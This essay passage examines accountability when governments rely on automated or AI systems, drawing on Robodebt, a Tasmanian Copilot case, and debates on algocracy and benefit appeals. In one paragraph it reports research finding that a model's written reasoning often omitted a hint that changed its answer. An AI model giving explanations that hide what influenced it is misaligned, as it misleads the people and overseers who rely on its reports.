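*AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, a November 2026 opinion article in The Point, describes a subtler case from Tasmania. The developer of a luxury hotel wanted major project status, and the state's planning minister relied on the developer's figures for new jobs, which the Treasury questioned. Officials replied that they had found the figures "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot. The Point objects that it isn't clear how Copilot could carry out such an analysis.

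The officials may have sincerely thought they had checked the figures. When questioned further, an official who used a chatbot to find comparable hotels can list them and defend the comparison, while one who can only repeat that the chatbot found the numbers reasonable has given no reason for accepting them.

### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme, which averaged people's income across the year, shows how long a government can avoid answering for an automated system. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$13,000 averaged A$500 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$500 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits, even though she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing.

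Before robodebt, officials asked employers for the missing details. Under robodebt, the government sent a letter and expected the recipient to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way was unlawful without new legislation. The government began the scheme in 2015 without changing the law, and sent letters in large numbers from 2016.

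Some people contested the debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against these rulings nor stopped the scheme, so the rulings, though correct, helped only people who contested their debts. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other recipients had no easy way to learn that the same argument had succeeded.

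In a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government finally conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

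The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that the 2014 advice had never reached Cabinet. In a sealed chapter, it referred a number of people to other authorities. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The commissioner could not penalise those who had already left.

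The Point argues that people, not machines, decided on robodebt, and that automated data-matching made it possible. That seems right, and it makes the case relevant to language models even though the technology was very different. A department that ignores its own lawyers and the tribunal will do so whatever software it uses, but automation lets it repeat the wrong in far more cases than caseworkers could handle.

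Other features of robodebt don't apply to language models. Anyone who saw the robodebt formula could find the mistake in it, and the government could identify the affected people because the formula had treated them all alike. A language model has no such formula. If it misreads some apologies and not others, the council may have to reopen thousands of claims to find the people it owes.

### What Lund needs in order to contest a refusal

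The royal commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language on their websites how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Lund needs something more specific to her own case, whatever rights the law already gives her.

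Fourie and colleagues argue that disclosure of a model's use should become fuller as its role moves from language to substance. Their own paper follows this rule, disclosing that a model helped to gather and combine sources, criticised parts of the text and drafted the summary table.

The rule is harder to apply to casework. Correcting the grammar of Lund's letter hardly needs a notice. But a summary of her file that omits the hospital letter can decide her claim, even though summarising may also look like a matter of language. The council should therefore treat a summary as substance whenever the official relies on it instead of the documents. It should also tell her in the letter who read the file, or that nobody did.

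A refusal is easier to contest when the letter gives reasons specific to the case. "You did not show a good reason for the delay" would fit any refusal. A better letter would explain that Lund's hospital stay accounts for seven of the eight weeks, and that nothing in her file accounts for the last one. She would then know what to send, perhaps a note from her doctor about the week she spent recovering.

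The record of the prompt and the output should include the council's instructions and the documents as the model received them. Lund may notice at once that page two of the hospital letter is missing, which an auditor who didn't know the letter could not see. Suppliers may object that their instructions are trade secrets, and the council may worry that claimants will learn which phrases succeed. These concerns are reasons to show some of the material only to the tribunal and Lund's representative, but not to keep it from everyone outside the council.

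**An appeal should go to a person who is free to reach a different decision.** The reviewer should read the file before seeing the model's recommendation and should be able to accept new evidence. A reviewer who can only check whether the model followed its instructions can't help Lund if the instructions are the problem.

Robodebt also suggests that a successful appeal should lead the council to look for similar cases. Suppose the model makes the same mistake with 200 people and each has a 2% chance of appealing. If they act independently, the chance that nobody appeals is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, so the council will almost certainly hear of the problem. But only about four people will appeal, and if the council corrects only their claims, about 196 people will remain without their money.

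All this takes time, so an office should count the cost of specific reasons and appeals before it automates a class of decisions.

### A model's explanation may not be the cause

The council might ask the model to write the reasons, but a convincing explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. When software prompts the model to explain why it refused Lund's eighth week, the model has no separate record of what produced the refusal. Bertina and Shakeri argue that explanations produced after a decision are at best approximate.

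Asking a model for its reasoning before its answer helps, but not enough. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had evidently changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a reader can't tell from a single explanation whether it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

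People also misjudge why they did things, so it would be unfair to demand perfect self-knowledge only of machines. Whether a decision-maker's self-knowledge matters depends on what the reasons are for. A tribunal deciding whether Lund should get the eighth week needs a justification, meaning facts and rules that support the result. An official can check a model's draft justification against the file and adopt it as the council's own, and the council loses the case if that justification turns out to be bad.

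An auditor who suspects that the model treats foreign names differently can find out only by changing the names and checking whether its answers change. The model's written explanation can't reveal this, so letters to claimants shouldn't present it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

### Can a good decision be illegitimate?

Some people will think this is too much procedure. If a model decides 97% of claims correctly and caseworkers decide 92% correctly, caseworkers will make 200 more wrong decisions over 4,000 claims. Someone who judges government by its results would ask why 200 claimants should lose money so that everyone can have a human decision-maker.

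In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that algocracy threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if it produces better results. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He reasons that legitimate public decisions must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.

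Danaher prefers to weigh both procedure and results. Judging by procedure alone could justify a process that treated everyone with respect but reliably led to disaster, and judging by results alone could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. He admits that algorithms have a lot in their favour. They can help an understaffed tax office find evasion, for example, and might discriminate less than officials do if their designers take care.

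He thinks people must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a system's decisions, though not every technical detail. Knowing the system's purpose and that it generally works isn't enough. He doubts that transparency rules will achieve this, because companies and governments have reasons for secrecy, and because new programs build on older ones until no single person understands the whole. He also thinks that dismantling these systems would sacrifice too much. He is pessimistic that people can either resist algocracy or adapt to it without losing other things they value.

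Human experts can be opaque too, as Danaher acknowledges. An experienced caseworker may sense that a claim is honest without being able to explain how they can tell. Language models also complicate his 2016 argument, because a chatbot can explain benefit rules at any hour in the claimant's own language. That could help people understand the law, but it wouldn't show them why a model had refused their claim.

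The argument from results works best where people agree on what a correct result is. They agree on the arithmetic of Lund's monthly payment, and few would give up accuracy there for the sake of participation. But for judgements of "good reason", the 97% figure measures only agreement with whoever labelled the test cases. People use fair procedures to settle disagreements about the right answer, so the value of a fair procedure doesn't depend only on how often it gets the answer right.

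*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues more broadly that AI systems, by their design, erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another. It calls current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". The effect on decisions matters most here. When software applies a rule automatically, the paper argues, the rule becomes invisible and nobody has occasion to question it. The institution also loses the employees who might have refused to go along. The paper's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 didn't report to his superiors an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a false alarm.

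Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that the work he is replying to seems to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work (the abstract of his reply is in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*). Real institutions are often slow and unfair, and AI might improve some of them. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, for instance, has to choose between imperfect help from a chatbot and no help.

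The law professor Paul Horwitz, reviewing both articles for Jotwell, suggests that they differ in how they treat risk. Perlman weighs costs against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing that losing civic institutions would be so catastrophic and irreversible that it calls for precaution. Horwitz adds that people were losing their commitment to institutions long before AI, and he compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire.

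Both sides can cite Robodebt. Early in 2017 Colleen Taylor, an employee who worked on the debts, wrote to the head of her department to warn that the scheme was treating people unjustly. A fully automated office would have had nobody in her position. But the department, though full of people, continued the scheme for almost three years after her warning. So a benefits office gains little from keeping staff who can object if managers are free to ignore them. Perlman's comparison of costs and benefits seems the better guide for a reversible decision about a week's rent, while precaution makes more sense when a government is about to dismiss the last people who know how to do the work.

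Voters have a cruder remedy, which is to remove the government. The economist Pierre Lemieux, a critic of the state, wrote for Econlib in 2024 that democracy's main advantage is that people can throw out rulers who harm a large majority of them. He thinks an AI government could hardly reproduce this, though he accepts that it might control its budget better than politicians do and that a single voter has practically no influence.

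Australians changed their government in May 2022, and the new one set up the robodebt inquiry that August. Elections can therefore bring consequences that a tribunal couldn't, provided that elected politicians chose the system and voters can find that out. They help Lund much less, because one week's rent for people leaving hospital won't decide an election.

### What the public accepts

Public opinion shows which arrangements people are likely to accept, though it can't settle whether a procedure is legitimate. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested this in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), an online experiment with 572 people in Germany. Each participant read about an EU budget that was decided by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by politicians with the help of AI.

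Participants thought that decisions by politicians alone gave citizens the most say, but they rated politicians with AI no differently from politicians without it on the quality of the process and the results. They tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. This supports an advisory role for AI, though participants were judging only a description of that role and couldn't know whether the politicians would read what they signed.

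Other surveys give a different impression. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries about replacing some of their members of parliament with an algorithm, and 51% of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of respondents in the United Kingdom were against. Some of those in favour may have been expressing a low opinion of their politicians, since the question was about replacing them.

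Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither asked people about a decision in their own case. A council that wants to know whether its claimants accept the system should ask them after they have received their decision letters, and report the answers separately for those whose claims it refused.
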